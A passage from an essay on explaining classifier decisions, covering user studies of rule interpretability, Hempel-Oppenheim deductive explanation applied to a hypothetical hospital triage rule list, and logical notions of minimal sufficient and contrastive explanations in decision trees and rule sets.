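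One explanation that Fürnkranz and colleagues consider is the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous with a character called Linda. Linda is 31, outspoken and concerned about social justice. In their experiment, 85% of people thought it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Given any description L,

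Pr(teller and feminist | L) ≤ Pr(teller | L).

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the mistake to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it matches a typical example. Linda sounds more like a feminist than like a bank teller.

But preferring a longer rule need not be a fallacy. Adding a condition to the "if" part can't make the rule cover more cases, but it may make the prediction more reliable for the cases that remain. People go wrong if they think the longer rule covers more cases, which they might do because "and" is ambiguous in ordinary language. For example, "He invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean that every guest was both. A nurse who read Rule 2 of the triage list this way would apply it to everyone who is 65 or over and to everyone with low blood pressure, and would label patient B "high".

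To test this, Fürnkranz and colleagues added questions to the entry quiz that people could answer only if they understood "and" in the logical sense. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and shrank for mushrooms. The share of people who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, which may be the more important result. Some who failed may have been careless, but anyone who misreads "and" can't apply even a short rule correctly.

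Other biases affected preferences. When people saw how often each film rule was right and how many films it covered, they favoured rules with a higher success rate and ignored the number of films, a bias called insensitivity to sample size. For example, one rule was right for 518 of 995 films (52%) and another for 29 of 55 (53%), but the second percentage is far less certain because it is based on fewer films. People also liked rules with at least one condition that seemed relevant to them. Fürnkranz and colleagues found no significant effect of the recognition heuristic, by which people rate familiar things more highly.

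Some reasons for preferring longer rules are sensible. "If it has a trunk, it is an elephant" is enough to identify elephants, but gives little idea of what they are like. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short, and preferred explanations that showed the weight of every attribute. They also cite Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), who asked 100 students to compare models. The students found larger models easier to understand in a domain they were expected to know well, and smaller ones easier in an unfamiliar domain.

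People may therefore not perform best with the explanations they prefer. In Huysmans's study, people both preferred the tables and did better with them, and people mostly answered faster with the alien rule sets they found easier. But Lage and colleagues point out that faster answers also meant a higher rate of pay. People may also prefer a long rule because they have misread it. Preferences usefully show which explanations people will accept, but they are poor evidence that people understand them.

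### Noticing a wrong prediction

People might catch a model's mistakes if they can read it, which is one practical reason for wanting readable models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some people could also see how much weight the model gave each feature.

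As expected, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. People who saw all eight weights were worse at this than the other groups. Seeing the two-feature model's weights didn't make people follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, though they would have done better by copying its predictions.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the weights, and therefore the source of the error, corrected it less than people who couldn't see them. The second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result.

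The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, warning people that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms also removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the visible weights probably overloaded people with information, so that they overlooked the odd number of bathrooms. Lage and colleagues cite a related finding by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan (2015) that very detailed explanations in clinical decision support systems increased trust but made people rely on the systems too much.

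The apartment model was a linear regression and the participants were not experts, so these results may not carry over to rule lists or to experts. The researchers themselves used the visible weights to work out which apartments the model would get wrong. A readable model can help someone who is looking for errors to find them, even if it makes other people less likely to notice them.

Spotting an error is also a poor test of whether someone can explain the output. To notice that patient A should not be low risk, a nurse has to know something about asthma and pneumonia that the triage list doesn't contain. A nurse who misses the error may still understand exactly how the list produced "low", but lacks a reason to doubt the decision, which is a matter of justification.

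## Explanation as a deductive argument

These experiments were all about how people cope with rules, but the account of explanation that philosophers of science have argued about most leaves people out. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) treats an explanation as an argument, and its soundness doesn't depend on whether anybody can follow it.

Their first example is a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises, because the glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room for the mercury. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. This explanation contains statements of particular conditions (the tube is glass, it contains mercury, the water is hot) and general laws (how glass and mercury expand). Together they logically imply that the column will fall and then rise. This is the deductive-nomological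 account of explanation (*nomos* is Greek for "law").

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation:

1. The explanandum follows logically from the explanans.
2. The explanans contains general laws, and the deduction needs them.
3. The explanans has empirical content, so that observation or experiment could in principle test it.
4. Every statement in the explanans is true.

They could have required strong evidence instead of truth. But then an explanation could be correct in one decade and incorrect in the next because of new findings. They thought it more natural to say that such an explanation had never been correct.

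On this account, explanation and prediction have the same form and differ only in whether the argument is given after the event or before it. "The car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed" is an incomplete explanation, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the blown tyre alone.

### Patient C's label as an argument

Patient C's label fits this form easily:

- C's record shows no asthma.
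- C's record shows an age of 65 or over.
- C's record shows low blood pressure.
- The hospital's program returns "high" for every patient whose record shows no asthma, an age of 65 or over and low blood pressure.
- Therefore, the program returned "high" for C.

The conclusion follows, but it wouldn't without the fourth statement, which serves as a law. Anyone can test that statement by entering a record of the kind it describes. The premises describe C's record rather than C's body, so they would still be true if a clerk had mistyped C's age.

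Condition 3 matters here because the decision function, considered mathematically, is just the table of eight inputs and their labels. It is true by definition that the function assigns "high" to C's combination of values, so no observation could test it. To explain an event in the hospital, the argument also needs the factual claim that the program computes this function. Hempel and Oppenheim allow definitional truths among the laws as long as the laws taken together have factual content. So a nurse who has mastered the table can explain C's label only if the table correctly describes the program.

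Some early rule-based systems gave explanations much like this one. MYCIN, which helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs, could show them the reasoning behind its advice. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024) argue in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* that AI researchers and philosophers of science independently moved from deductive models of explanation to statistical ones.

### Whether a classifier's rule can be a law

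Not every true general statement is a law. Suppose a basket happens to contain only red apples. "Every apple in this basket is red" is then true, but Hempel and Oppenheim would not accept it as an explanation of why one of the apples is red. They suggest two possible faults, that it covers only a limited number of things and that it refers to a particular object, the basket.

The general statement about the triage program covers any number of patients, but it refers to one particular artefact and is true only of that program. Another hospital may use a different list.

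But Hempel and Oppenheim allow some statements about particular objects to count as laws. They would call a true generalisation about how bodies fall on the moon a "derivative" law, because it follows from more fundamental ones. They even suggest that "all the sixteen ice cubes in this refrigerator's tray are below 10 °C" might qualify. The statement about the program seems to be a derivative law too, since it follows from how processors work in general and how programmers have set this one up.

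Unlike the generalisation about the basket, the one about the program also supports counterfactual claims, and it does so for every possible record. B would have got "high" if B's record had shown an age of 65 or over, whereas a green apple would not turn red if someone put it in the basket. The generalisation about the program also has no exceptions, unlike most generalisations in medicine. Its weakness is that it will stop being true when the hospital updates the program.

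Liu and Lorini (2021), in *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems*, avoid the question of laws by following the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, for whom an explanation needs only a generalisation that relates changes in one variable to changes in another and remains stable when those variables change. The program's rules easily meet this standard. Trained neural networks are more controversial, and Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, doubt that a network instantiates a law.

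Michael Scriven, an early critic of Hempel, thought that an explanation need not include the law. Suppose a car's radiator burst because the owner left the car outside on a freezing night without antifreeze. As Wesley Salmon recounts in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, Scriven held that this is already a complete explanation, and that the law that water expands when it freezes only justifies it if someone challenges it. Similarly, a nurse who knows the triage list would probably mention C's features but no rule. Hempel accepted that people may leave out a law that everyone present knows, so the disagreement is about whether the rule was an unstated premise, which seems to make little difference for C's label.

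### Two generalisations that sound alike

Readers can also confuse output with outcome in the general premise. The statement about the program sounds much like a statement about illness: "All patients without asthma who are 65 or over and have low blood pressure are at high risk of dying." If this replaces the fourth premise, and the other premises are true of C's body as well as C's record, the conclusion is that C is at high risk of dying, not that the program returned "high".

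The first generalisation does not support the second. Programmers could make a computer return "high" for every left-handed patient. The generalisation that left-handed patients get "high" would then hold without exception, but those patients would be in no more danger than before.

Under Rule 1, the program returns "low" for every patient with asthma, and this can explain A's label. But "every patient with asthma is at low risk" is almost certainly false, so by condition 4 it can't explain why A survived. Even if it were true of everyone in the hospital's records, it might be true only by accident, like "every apple in the basket is red".

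### Rules that hold only mostly

Most generalisations about patients have exceptions, so no one can deduce from them what will happen to a particular patient. Hempel (1962), in *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, therefore added an inductive kind of explanation, which became known as the inductive-statistical model. In Hempel's main example, John Jones recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin. Let F stand for having the infection and taking penicillin, and G for recovering quickly. The argument is:

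- Pr(G | F) = r, where r is close to 1.
- Jones is F.
- Therefore, with probability r, Jones is G.

The premises don't guarantee that Jones recovers quickly, but they show that it was to be expected.

Unlike a deduction, this kind of argument can fail when someone adds a true premise. In a deduction, if *p* implies *q*, then *p* together with any further statement still implies *q*. But suppose Jones has a penicillin-resistant strain of the bacteria, so the probability of a quick recovery is close to 0. Now there are two strong arguments with true premises, one for a quick recovery and one against it.

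Hempel's solution was the requirement of maximal specificity. Roughly, if people know that a case belongs to a narrower class, the probability in the argument must equal the probability for that class. Whether a probabilistic argument explains something therefore depends on what people know at the time, which is not true of deductive explanations.

Rules that describe an opaque classifier from outside often have exceptions, unlike the triage program's rules, so explanations that use them often need the inductive-statistical model. Suppose the lender's opaque model denies 95% of the applicants who fit LORE's rule about young people without jobs. The rule then gives an inductive-statistical explanation of one such denial, with r = 0.95. But if the model denies only 10% of those who also have a wealthy guarantor, the rule doesn't explain the denial of an applicant who is known to have one.

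Some rule lists, such as the Titanic list of Letham and colleagues, give probabilities. That list gives women and children in first class a 96% chance of survival, which is high enough to explain why one of them survived. The chance for women and children in third class is 44%, which is too close to even to explain either a survival or a death. The chance for adult men is 21%, which may explain why a man died but could never explain why one survived.

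### Improbable events

It seems odd that the same percentage could explain why some men died but not why the others lived. Richard Jeffrey in 1969 and Salmon in 1970 generalized this objection. They argued, as Kitcher reports in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, that requiring a high probability rules out apparently good explanations of improbable events.

Scriven had already described such a case. Paresis is a late form of syphilis, and only people with untreated syphilis get it. If someone has paresis, the untreated syphilis explains it. But only about 25% of people with latent untreated syphilis develop paresis, so the correct prediction for any one of them is that they won't.

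Pneumonia is probably similar. Suppose 30% of patients like C die, which a hospital could reasonably call a high risk. If C dies, C's age and low blood pressure still can't explain the death by Hempel's standard, because the argument gives survival a higher probability than death.

Peter Railton, whose work Salmon discusses in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, thought Hempel had combined two demands that can conflict: that the event fall under a law and that it was to be expected. The decay of a radioactive atom, for example, may be very improbable even though physicists know exactly which statistical law governs it. Railton kept only the demand for a law.

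Jeffrey's objection seems right about C's death, but it doesn't apply to C's label. Given C's record, the program returns "high" with probability 1. The objection would apply to a classifier's output only if the classifier assigned its labels partly at random.

### The flagpole and its shadow

Another objection is about direction. In an example from Sylvain Bromberger, a flagpole of height *h* stands on level ground while the sun is at an elevation θ. Since light travels in straight lines, the length of the shadow is

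s = h / tan θ.

The height h of a pole, the length s of its shadow and the sun's elevation θ are related by h = s · tan θ. If the pole is 10 metres high and the sun is at 45°, we can deduce that the shadow is 10 metres long, and this deduction seems to explain the shadow's length. We can also use the equation to deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length. This second deduction fits the deductive account of explanation as well as the first, but few people would say that the pole is 10 metres high because its shadow is 10 metres long.

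The same kind of argument applies to patient A, who is over 65, has low blood pressure and was labelled "low". Among patients over 65 with low blood pressure, the program returns "low" only for those with asthma. Therefore, A has asthma. An insurer who saw A's label could discover the asthma this way, even though the label is not the reason A has it.

Salmon gives a related example, in which a barometer falls sharply before a storm. The reading predicts the storm but doesn't explain it, since the condition of the atmosphere causes both. The label "high" may be related to C's death in the same way, predicting it very well without helping to cause it. So some predictions don't explain what they predict, even if every deductive explanation could have served as a prediction.

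One repair is to require that the premises be about earlier events than the conclusion. Hempel considered this and declined to add it. For a classifier, a simpler repair is to allow only features and rules as premises and only labels as conclusions. Liu and Lorini point out that the only dependencies in a classifier are between the input variables and the single output, so many disputes about causation don't arise.

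This blocks the argument about A's asthma, but the restriction doesn't come from logic. Suppose a program has one feature, low blood pressure, and returns "high" for patients who have it and "low" for everyone else. Using the program's two-row table, one can deduce the label from the blood pressure or the blood pressure from the label. The blood pressure explains the label because the program takes the blood pressure as input and produces the label as output.

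Bromberger tried to use the form of the general statement to determine the direction of explanation. He proposed that people ask why something happened when it departs from a general rule, and that the answer completes the rule with an "unless". This suits a rule list with a default, such as one where no patient gets "high" unless the patient is 65 or over, has low blood pressure and has no asthma. The reversed statement would be that no patient aged 65 or over with low blood pressure has asthma unless the program returns "low". That is false, because some such patients have asthma but the program has never labelled them. But it becomes true if it is limited to patients the program has labelled, so the proposal seems to allow the backward argument after all. Salmon reports that Paul Teller showed that the proposal fails even for the cases it was meant to cover.

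In unusual cases, a shadow does help to explain a height. Bas van Fraassen argued that the length of a tower's shadow can explain the tower's height if the builder wanted a shadow of that length. Kitcher replies that the builder's plans then explain the height, and that the shadow's length only gives information about those plans. Similarly, if a doctor entered C's age as 65 instead of 56 so that C would get "high" and a bed, any explanation of the recorded age would include the label, but only because the doctor wanted it.

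### Hexed salt and birth-control pills

The deductive-nomological account also lets in irrelevant premises. In an example that Kitcher traces to Henry Kyburg, someone casts a dissolving spell on some table salt. All table salt hexed with this spell dissolves in water, so this salt dissolved when someone put it in water. The argument is valid and its premises are true, but the spell is irrelevant to why the salt dissolved. Condition 2 doesn't rule the argument out, because it requires only that the deduction depend on the law, and "all hexed salt dissolves" is the only law in the argument.

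For the triage program, the irrelevant fact could be the day of the week. Suppose C came in on a Tuesday. The program returns "high" for every patient who comes in on a Tuesday with no asthma, an age of 65 or over and low blood pressure. Like the original generalisation, this one is true without exception. Some readers might even prefer it, since Fürnkranz and colleagues found that people sometimes think longer rules more plausible.

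The reference to Tuesday is easy to remove, because the conclusion still follows without it. Salmon says several technical devices can exclude examples like the hexed salt from deductive explanations, and logicians who study classifiers have precise methods for removing redundant conditions.

Salmon's other well-known example is harder. John Jones takes his wife's birth-control pills and doesn't become pregnant, and no man who regularly takes these pills becomes pregnant. Here too one can drop a premise, but it isn't obvious which one. If we assume for simplicity that the pills never fail, we can argue that nobody who takes them becomes pregnant, Jones takes them, and so Jones doesn't become pregnant. This argument doesn't mention that Jones is a man, and none of its premises is redundant, yet the pills made no difference to whether Jones became pregnant.

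Patient D's label has the same structure. The program returns "low" for every patient with asthma, and D has asthma. Neither premise is redundant, yet D is under 65 and would have got "low" even without asthma. People know enough about bodies to see that Jones's sex matters and the pills don't. The table of eight inputs doesn't show whether D's asthma or age matters in the same way, since an equally good argument starts from D's age.

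### The third dogma

In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine attacked what he called two dogmas of empiricism. Salmon, in *A Third Dogma of Empiricism* (1997), argues that there is a third, the thesis that scientific explanations are arguments. He asks its defenders three questions. Why are irrelevant premises harmless in an argument when they ruin an explanation? Can events with low probability be explained? And why must explanations, but not arguments, follow the order of time?

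Astronomers can deduce an eclipse from the positions of the sun, moon and earth either a week before it or a week after it. Both deductions are valid, but hardly anyone would say that the later positions explain the eclipse.

The same difficulties support the stronger conclusion that adding a fifth condition to Hempel and Oppenheim's four may not be enough. Adding a premise never makes a valid deduction invalid, so validity can't distinguish relevant premises from irrelevant ones. Salmon proposes instead that explaining an event means showing the causal mechanisms responsible for it.

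A defender could answer that people may still state such an explanation as an argument. According to eCampusOntario's *8 Reasons Why Arguments and Explanations are Different*, the two generally differ in how people use them, and something can be both. For example, a relative who doubts that the program returned "high" for C could take the deduction from C's record as evidence that it did, while a relative who has seen the label could take the same deduction as an explanation. This is a fair point about how people use arguments, but it doesn't show which valid arguments explain.

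### Kitcher's defence

Kitcher agrees with Hempel that an ideal explanation is a derivation, but denies that we can judge derivations one at a time. A derivation explains its conclusion if it belongs to the "explanatory store", the set of derivations that best unifies what scientists accept. This set best balances using few patterns of argument against deriving many conclusions.

A pattern is an argument with blanks in it. Kitcher's example begins with the statement that organisms homozygous for the sickling allele (with two copies of it) develop sickle-cell anaemia. Replacing the specific terms with letters gives "Organisms homozygous for A develop P", which biologists can fill in with other genes and traits. *Explanatory Unification* (Kitcher, 1981) presents this as an unofficial view that the logical empiricists, the school Hempel belonged to, had sometimes suggested.

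*Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (Valentino and Freitas, 2022) describes how unification is supposed to handle the counterexamples. If two arguments unify equally many phenomena, the one with fewer premises is better, which excludes the argument that cites birth-control pills. Backward arguments generally lead to fewer conclusions, which excludes deriving the flagpole's height from its shadow.

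In the forward pattern, the premises are that a patient's record has certain values and that a certain rule is the first to fit them, and the conclusion is that the program returns that rule's label. This pattern gives the label for all eight of the triage program's inputs, and it works for any other rule list once that list's rules are filled in. In the backward pattern, one infers whether a patient has asthma from the label and the other two features. This works for only two of the eight inputs, those of A and C, because the other six get "low" with or without asthma.

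But for the program with a single feature, both patterns work for every input, so the count is tied. Kitcher could reply that the backward pattern is unnecessary because doctors already need another pattern to explain the blood pressure of people the program has never labelled. That may be right, but it is strange to need physiology to decide in which direction to read a two-row table. In *Unification*, Gijsbers argues more generally that Kitcher's theory can't produce the time asymmetry of causal explanation, and that unification can't separate laws from accidental generalisations.

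Kitcher is more convincing about why a valid deduction can be disappointing. "All copper expands when heated" does little to explain why this piece of copper expanded. People who ask about one case often want to know why the regularity holds. C's family might be similarly disappointed to hear that everyone with a record like C's gets "high".

Hempel and Oppenheim would explain a regularity by deducing it from a more general one. But they admitted in a footnote that they couldn't say which of these deductions explain anything, because every law follows trivially from itself joined to some other law. Rule 2 follows from the complete triage list in this way. So although the list explains C's label, it can't explain why it contains Rule 2. To explain that, one would have to look at the training data and the learner.

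### What is left for a known function

A program with a known, deterministic decision function is close to an ideal case for Hempel and Oppenheim's account. The dispute over laws matters little here, because the program's rules have no exceptions and support any counterfactual one could ask about. The problem of explaining improbable events doesn't arise, because the program is deterministic. The direction of explanation is also clear, although it comes from how the program works and not from the deduction.

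Only the objection about irrelevance still applies. Knowing the whole function helps to remove conditions that never affect any label, such as Tuesday, but it doesn't help in the same way with conditions that affect some labels and not others, such as asthma. Someone who has the table can deduce D's label from D's asthma or from D's age, and Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions for an explanation give no reason to prefer either deduction.

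## Smallest sufficient conditions and redundant ones

Computer scientists who analyse classifiers with logic use a stricter version of explanation by argument. They also want facts about a case that guarantee its label, but they remove every fact that isn't needed for the guarantee, such as the day of the week, which is as irrelevant as the spell on the hexed salt.

### Guaranteeing a label and changing it

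Let κ be a decision function and v = (v₁, …, vₘ) a case with the label c. A set X of features is sufficient for this label if every possible case that shares v's values for the features in X also gets c:

for all x in F: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X, then κ(x) = c.

X is a smallest sufficient condition if it is sufficient and removing any one of its features would make it insufficient. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) call this an abductive explanation in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) calls it a minimal sufficient reason and equates it with the prime implicant, an older notion from logic.

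A sufficient condition is "smallest" if none of its features is redundant, so a case may have one smallest condition with two features and another with five. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) uses the term "minimum-size" for those with the fewest features.

A contrastive explanation is about changing the label. It is a set Y of features whose values someone could alter, leaving all the others alone, so that the label changes:

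for some x in F: xᵢ = vᵢ for every i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

Again, no smaller part of Y may be enough.

The table applies both definitions to the triage list. The third column shows what a nurse would cite after working through the rules: the conditions of the rule that applies and the first condition that fails in each earlier rule.

| Patient | Label | From reading the list | Smallest sufficient conditions | Contrastive explanations |
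|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | low | asthma | asthma | asthma |
| B | low | no asthma, under 65 | under 65 | age |
| C | high | no asthma, 65 or over, low blood pressure | all three together | asthma; age; blood pressure (any one) |
| D | low | asthma | asthma; under 65 (either one) | asthma and age together |

For B, the nurse has to get past Rule 1 first and so mentions that B has no asthma. But B's age is enough to determine the label, because all four inputs with an age under 65 get "low". D has two smallest sufficient conditions, and only changing both features changes D's label.

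Each of the last two columns can be derived from the other. A hitting set for several sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave one of those sets without a shared member. Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that a case's smallest sufficient conditions are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and that its contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its smallest sufficient conditions. C has three contrastive explanations with one feature each, so its only smallest sufficient condition contains all three features. D has one contrastive explanation with two features, so each of those features alone is a smallest sufficient condition.

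A set of features is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive explanation. Suppose X is sufficient but shares no feature with some contrastive explanation Y. Then altering Y could change the label while everything in X stayed fixed, which contradicts the sufficiency of X. Conversely, if a set is not sufficient, altering only features outside it can change the label. Those features include a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with the set.

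### Dropping one feature at a time

A short algorithm finds one smallest sufficient condition:

1. Start with all the features of the case.
2. Drop one feature, so that its value can vary.
3. Check whether any possible case that matches the remaining features gets a different label. If so, put the feature back.
4. Do the same for every other feature in turn.

One pass is enough, because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. If the algorithm couldn't drop a feature when more features were still in place, that feature can't become redundant later.

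For D, suppose the algorithm tries removing asthma first. It can, because patients under 65 with low blood pressure get "low" with or without asthma. It must keep age, because patient C also has low blood pressure but gets "high". It can then remove blood pressure, which leaves "under 65". If the algorithm tries removing age first, it ends with "asthma". *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) notes that the result depends on the order and need not have the fewest possible features.

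The difficulty of step 3 depends on the classifier. For the triage table, one can look through eight rows. For a decision tree, Izza and colleagues check whether any path to a different label is still open, and the total work is at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. Finding a condition with the fewest features is NP-hard even for trees, so no known algorithm is efficient for all of them.

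*Procedure without Judgment* uses the task to test small language models. The model receives a case and its label but not the classifier. Before answering, it can query what label another case would get or whether a given set of features is sufficient.

### Redundant conditions in decision trees

People usually explain a decision tree's output by listing the conditions on the path that the case followed. Izza and colleagues show that such paths often contain conditions that aren't needed to guarantee the output. In one of their examples, a textbook tree predicts whether someone will read or skip a message. After three tests, it predicts "reads" for a short follow-up message from a known author. But it also predicts "reads" for short messages that start a new thread, whoever wrote them, so "short" and "known author" are enough to guarantee that prediction.

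For some functions no tree can avoid this. Consider a function that returns 1 if at least one of *m* yes-or-no features is present:

f(x₁, …, xₘ) = x₁ or x₂ or … or xₘ.

If the first feature the tree tests is present, that determines the label, whichever feature it is. If it is absent, the tree must test the remaining *m* − 1 features in the same way. On one path, therefore, the first *m* − 1 features are absent and the last is present. This path has *m* conditions, although the last one alone guarantees the label.

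The triage function has this form, since a patient gets "low" if the patient has asthma, is under 65, or doesn't have low blood pressure. A tree that tests these in order needs three tests for a patient of 70 without asthma whose blood pressure isn't low, even though the blood pressure alone is enough for "low". Two of the tree's four paths contain redundant tests. Testing the features in a different order would change which tests are redundant, but wouldn't remove the redundancy.

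A tree has no redundancy only if the conditions on every path form a smallest sufficient condition. Izza and colleagues argue that few functions have such a tree, and their experiments suggest the same. They trained trees on 67 public datasets with IAI, a program that aims to produce interpretable trees, and ITI, an older program. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the IAI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees had redundant conditions. These paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of all possible inputs, respectively. In an IAI tree for evaluating cars, 86% of the paths had redundant conditions, and those paths covered 89% of the inputs.

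Deeper trees seem to have much more redundancy in their paths. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020), which reports earlier results from the same project, includes two trees for a mortality dataset. The IAI tree was six levels deep and had redundant conditions on 8% of its paths, while the ITI tree was 26 levels deep and had redundant conditions on 61%. In another deep tree, a single path with ten tests had 39 different smallest sufficient conditions, each using two to four features.

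Small trees can also have redundant conditions. Rudin helped develop OSDT, which searches for trees that are accurate and small. Its tree for noughts and crosses has a path that tests five squares, even though an X in both right-hand corners is enough to guarantee the label. In the published trees from OSDT and its successor that Izza and colleagues checked, between 55% and 75% of the paths had redundant conditions.

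Removing the redundancy costs almost nothing. It took 0.06 seconds per IAI tree on average, compared with 70 seconds to train one.

### Two conditions for one patient

Izza and colleagues look for sufficient conditions only among the features on the case's own path. They think even a sufficient condition from elsewhere in the tree gives little insight into why the cases on this path get their label. This would make asthma the explanation in D's case, since the triage tree tests D only for asthma.

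However, a tree that tests age first computes the same function and would favour "under 65". The restriction makes sense for explaining how a particular program arrived at D's label. But the decision function doesn't specify any order of tests, so there are still two answers for it.

*Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) combines them into a "complete reason" for the decision, which is the weakest condition that guarantees the label and uses only the case's own feature values, joined by "and" and "or". D's complete reason is "asthma or under 65". This avoids an arbitrary choice between the two, but it will not satisfy a nurse who asks which one it was.

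For a feature with many values, such as a patient's age, a sufficient condition that fixes the value at exactly 71 is much less informative than one that requires 65 or over. Darwiche therefore also defines a general reason, which may use ranges. In one example, a classifier returns yes for a person aged 42 with a body mass index of 28. The general reason is that the person is at least 18 with an index of at least 27, or at least 40 with an index of at least 25.

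### Whether people can find these conditions in a rule list

In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that even models widely regarded as interpretable need computed explanations. They call a model comprehensible only if a person who inspects it can find a set of features that is sufficient for the label and contains nothing redundant. Meeting this standard is much harder than applying the model correctly. A nurse could label every patient correctly and still not meet the standard, by saying that B got "low" for having no asthma and being under 65.

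Sufficient conditions are harder to read from a rule list than from a tree. A rule's own conditions may not be sufficient, because an earlier rule can apply first, as patient A shows for Rule 2. Later rules can also make a condition redundant. In one of their examples, a reader would naturally cite three features, but one is redundant because changing it would only pass the case on to a later rule with the same label.

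Marques-Silva and Ignatiev measured how many conditions are redundant in the explanations people would get by reading decision trees and lists. For the worst datasets, the average share of redundant conditions reached about 60% in IAI trees and about 50% in lists from the program CN2. For some individual cases, the share was between 80% and 100%. They also found that at least 10 of the 19 conditions on one path of a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease were redundant.

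Finding out what would change a label can be harder still. Deciding whether a rule list's label can be changed at all is NP-complete. The proof takes a logical formula made of clauses, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true, and turns it into a rule list. For every clause, the list has a rule that returns 0 if the clause is false. After these, a rule returns 1 if an extra feature is present. A case that gets 0 can then get 1 only if some combination of values makes all the clauses true, and deciding whether such a combination exists is known to be NP-complete. Trees are easier, because each path to another label shows one way to change the label.

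These results support using computed explanations for long lists, but they give weaker support for using them for short ones. The NP-completeness result is about the worst case, and anyone can work out what would change a label in the triage list. Some of the redundancy may also come from how the experiment reads lists. As Marques-Silva and Ignatiev describe it, the reader cites a failed condition from every earlier rule, but elsewhere in the same paper they suggest citing one only from earlier rules with a different label. A nurse who did this for B would skip Rule 1, which also returns "low", and arrive at "under 65" directly.

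They conjecture, plausibly, that any method simple enough to use by hand will leave some redundancy. But their experiments involved no people, so how much redundancy a trained reader would leave is an open question.

### Classifiers with a short explanation for every case

Another approach is to choose classifiers that never need long explanations. In *Interpretable DNFs*, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) call a classifier interpretable if every case has a smallest sufficient condition with at most *k* features, for some small *k*. A formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is a rule set in logical notation, and in a *k*-DNF no rule has more than *k* conditions.

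They show that, for a classifier with yes-or-no features and two labels, every case has such a condition exactly when each label can be written as a *k*-DNF. If a short rule assigns a case its label, the rule's conditions are sufficient. Conversely, if every case has a short sufficient condition, these conditions together can serve as the rules.

For the triage function, "high" needs one rule with three conditions, while "low" needs three rules with one condition each. So no patient's label needs more than three features to explain it. That is trivial when there are only three features, but Cooper and colleagues prove a bound that holds however many features the classifier has. If no decision needs more than *k* features to explain it, *k*ᵏ rules per label are always enough. With *k* = 3 and two labels, at most 54 explanations would cover every decision, even if the hospital recorded a thousand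 features.

Short sufficient conditions also guarantee short contrastive explanations. If any case with the other label has a sufficient condition of at most *k* features, giving those features the same values in the original case will change its label. The converse is false. If a classifier returns "yes" when an even number of its 20 features are present, changing any one feature changes the label, but a sufficient condition has to list all 20.

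A tree of depth *k* always meets this standard, since no path has more than *k* conditions. But some functions that meet it need much deeper trees. If a classifier returns the majority result of five yes-or-no tests, any three results that agree guarantee the label. A tree still needs a path with all five tests, because the first four may split evenly.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a new family of rule sets, nested *k*-DNFs, and compare them with ordinary trees of depth *k* on 11 datasets. They learned one rule set for each label. The results were mixed. On lymphography data with *k* = 3, the better of the two rule sets was 87.1% accurate and the tree 79.9%. On noughts and crosses with *k* = 5, the tree was more accurate, at 91.0% to 78.1%. They used a simple learning method and expect better ones to make the rule sets more accurate.

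### In defence of the redundant path

One could reply that people may be better off with a path they can follow, even if parts of it are redundant. A nurse can check the path for B by answering two questions in order. To check that "under 65" is enough, the nurse has to make sure that no other path for someone under 65 leads to "high". The path also shows what the program did, which the shorter condition leaves out.

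Evidence on whether people prefer short explanations is mixed. Fürnkranz and colleagues found no general preference for short rules, and the doctors in Kononenko's study rejected some rules as too short. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) reports that people often prefer explanations that cite more causal mechanisms, though it also says that shorter ones often seem better. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) cites cognitive science research showing that people generally prefer short explanations.

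*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a paper on software agents, notes that people may also prefer explanations that help them less. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* counts a message as redundant if a shorter one would be just as useful to the listener, so redundancy depends on what the listener has to decide. If B's nurse wants to know whether to double-check the asthma entry, "under 65" is more useful than the whole path, because it implies that the entry doesn't matter.

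Redundant conditions can also mislead. Having asthma would have made no difference to B's label, but someone who hears that B got "low" for being under 65 and having no asthma will probably think that asthma would have made it worse. Izza and colleagues worry that unnecessary conditions could distract doctors from the symptoms that matter for a diagnosis.

The reply seems reasonable for a path with two or three conditions, where the extra reading takes a few seconds, but it is much less convincing for a path with 19. Since computers can find the redundant conditions almost instantly, a hospital could show its staff the whole path with those conditions greyed out.

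### The whole record is always sufficient

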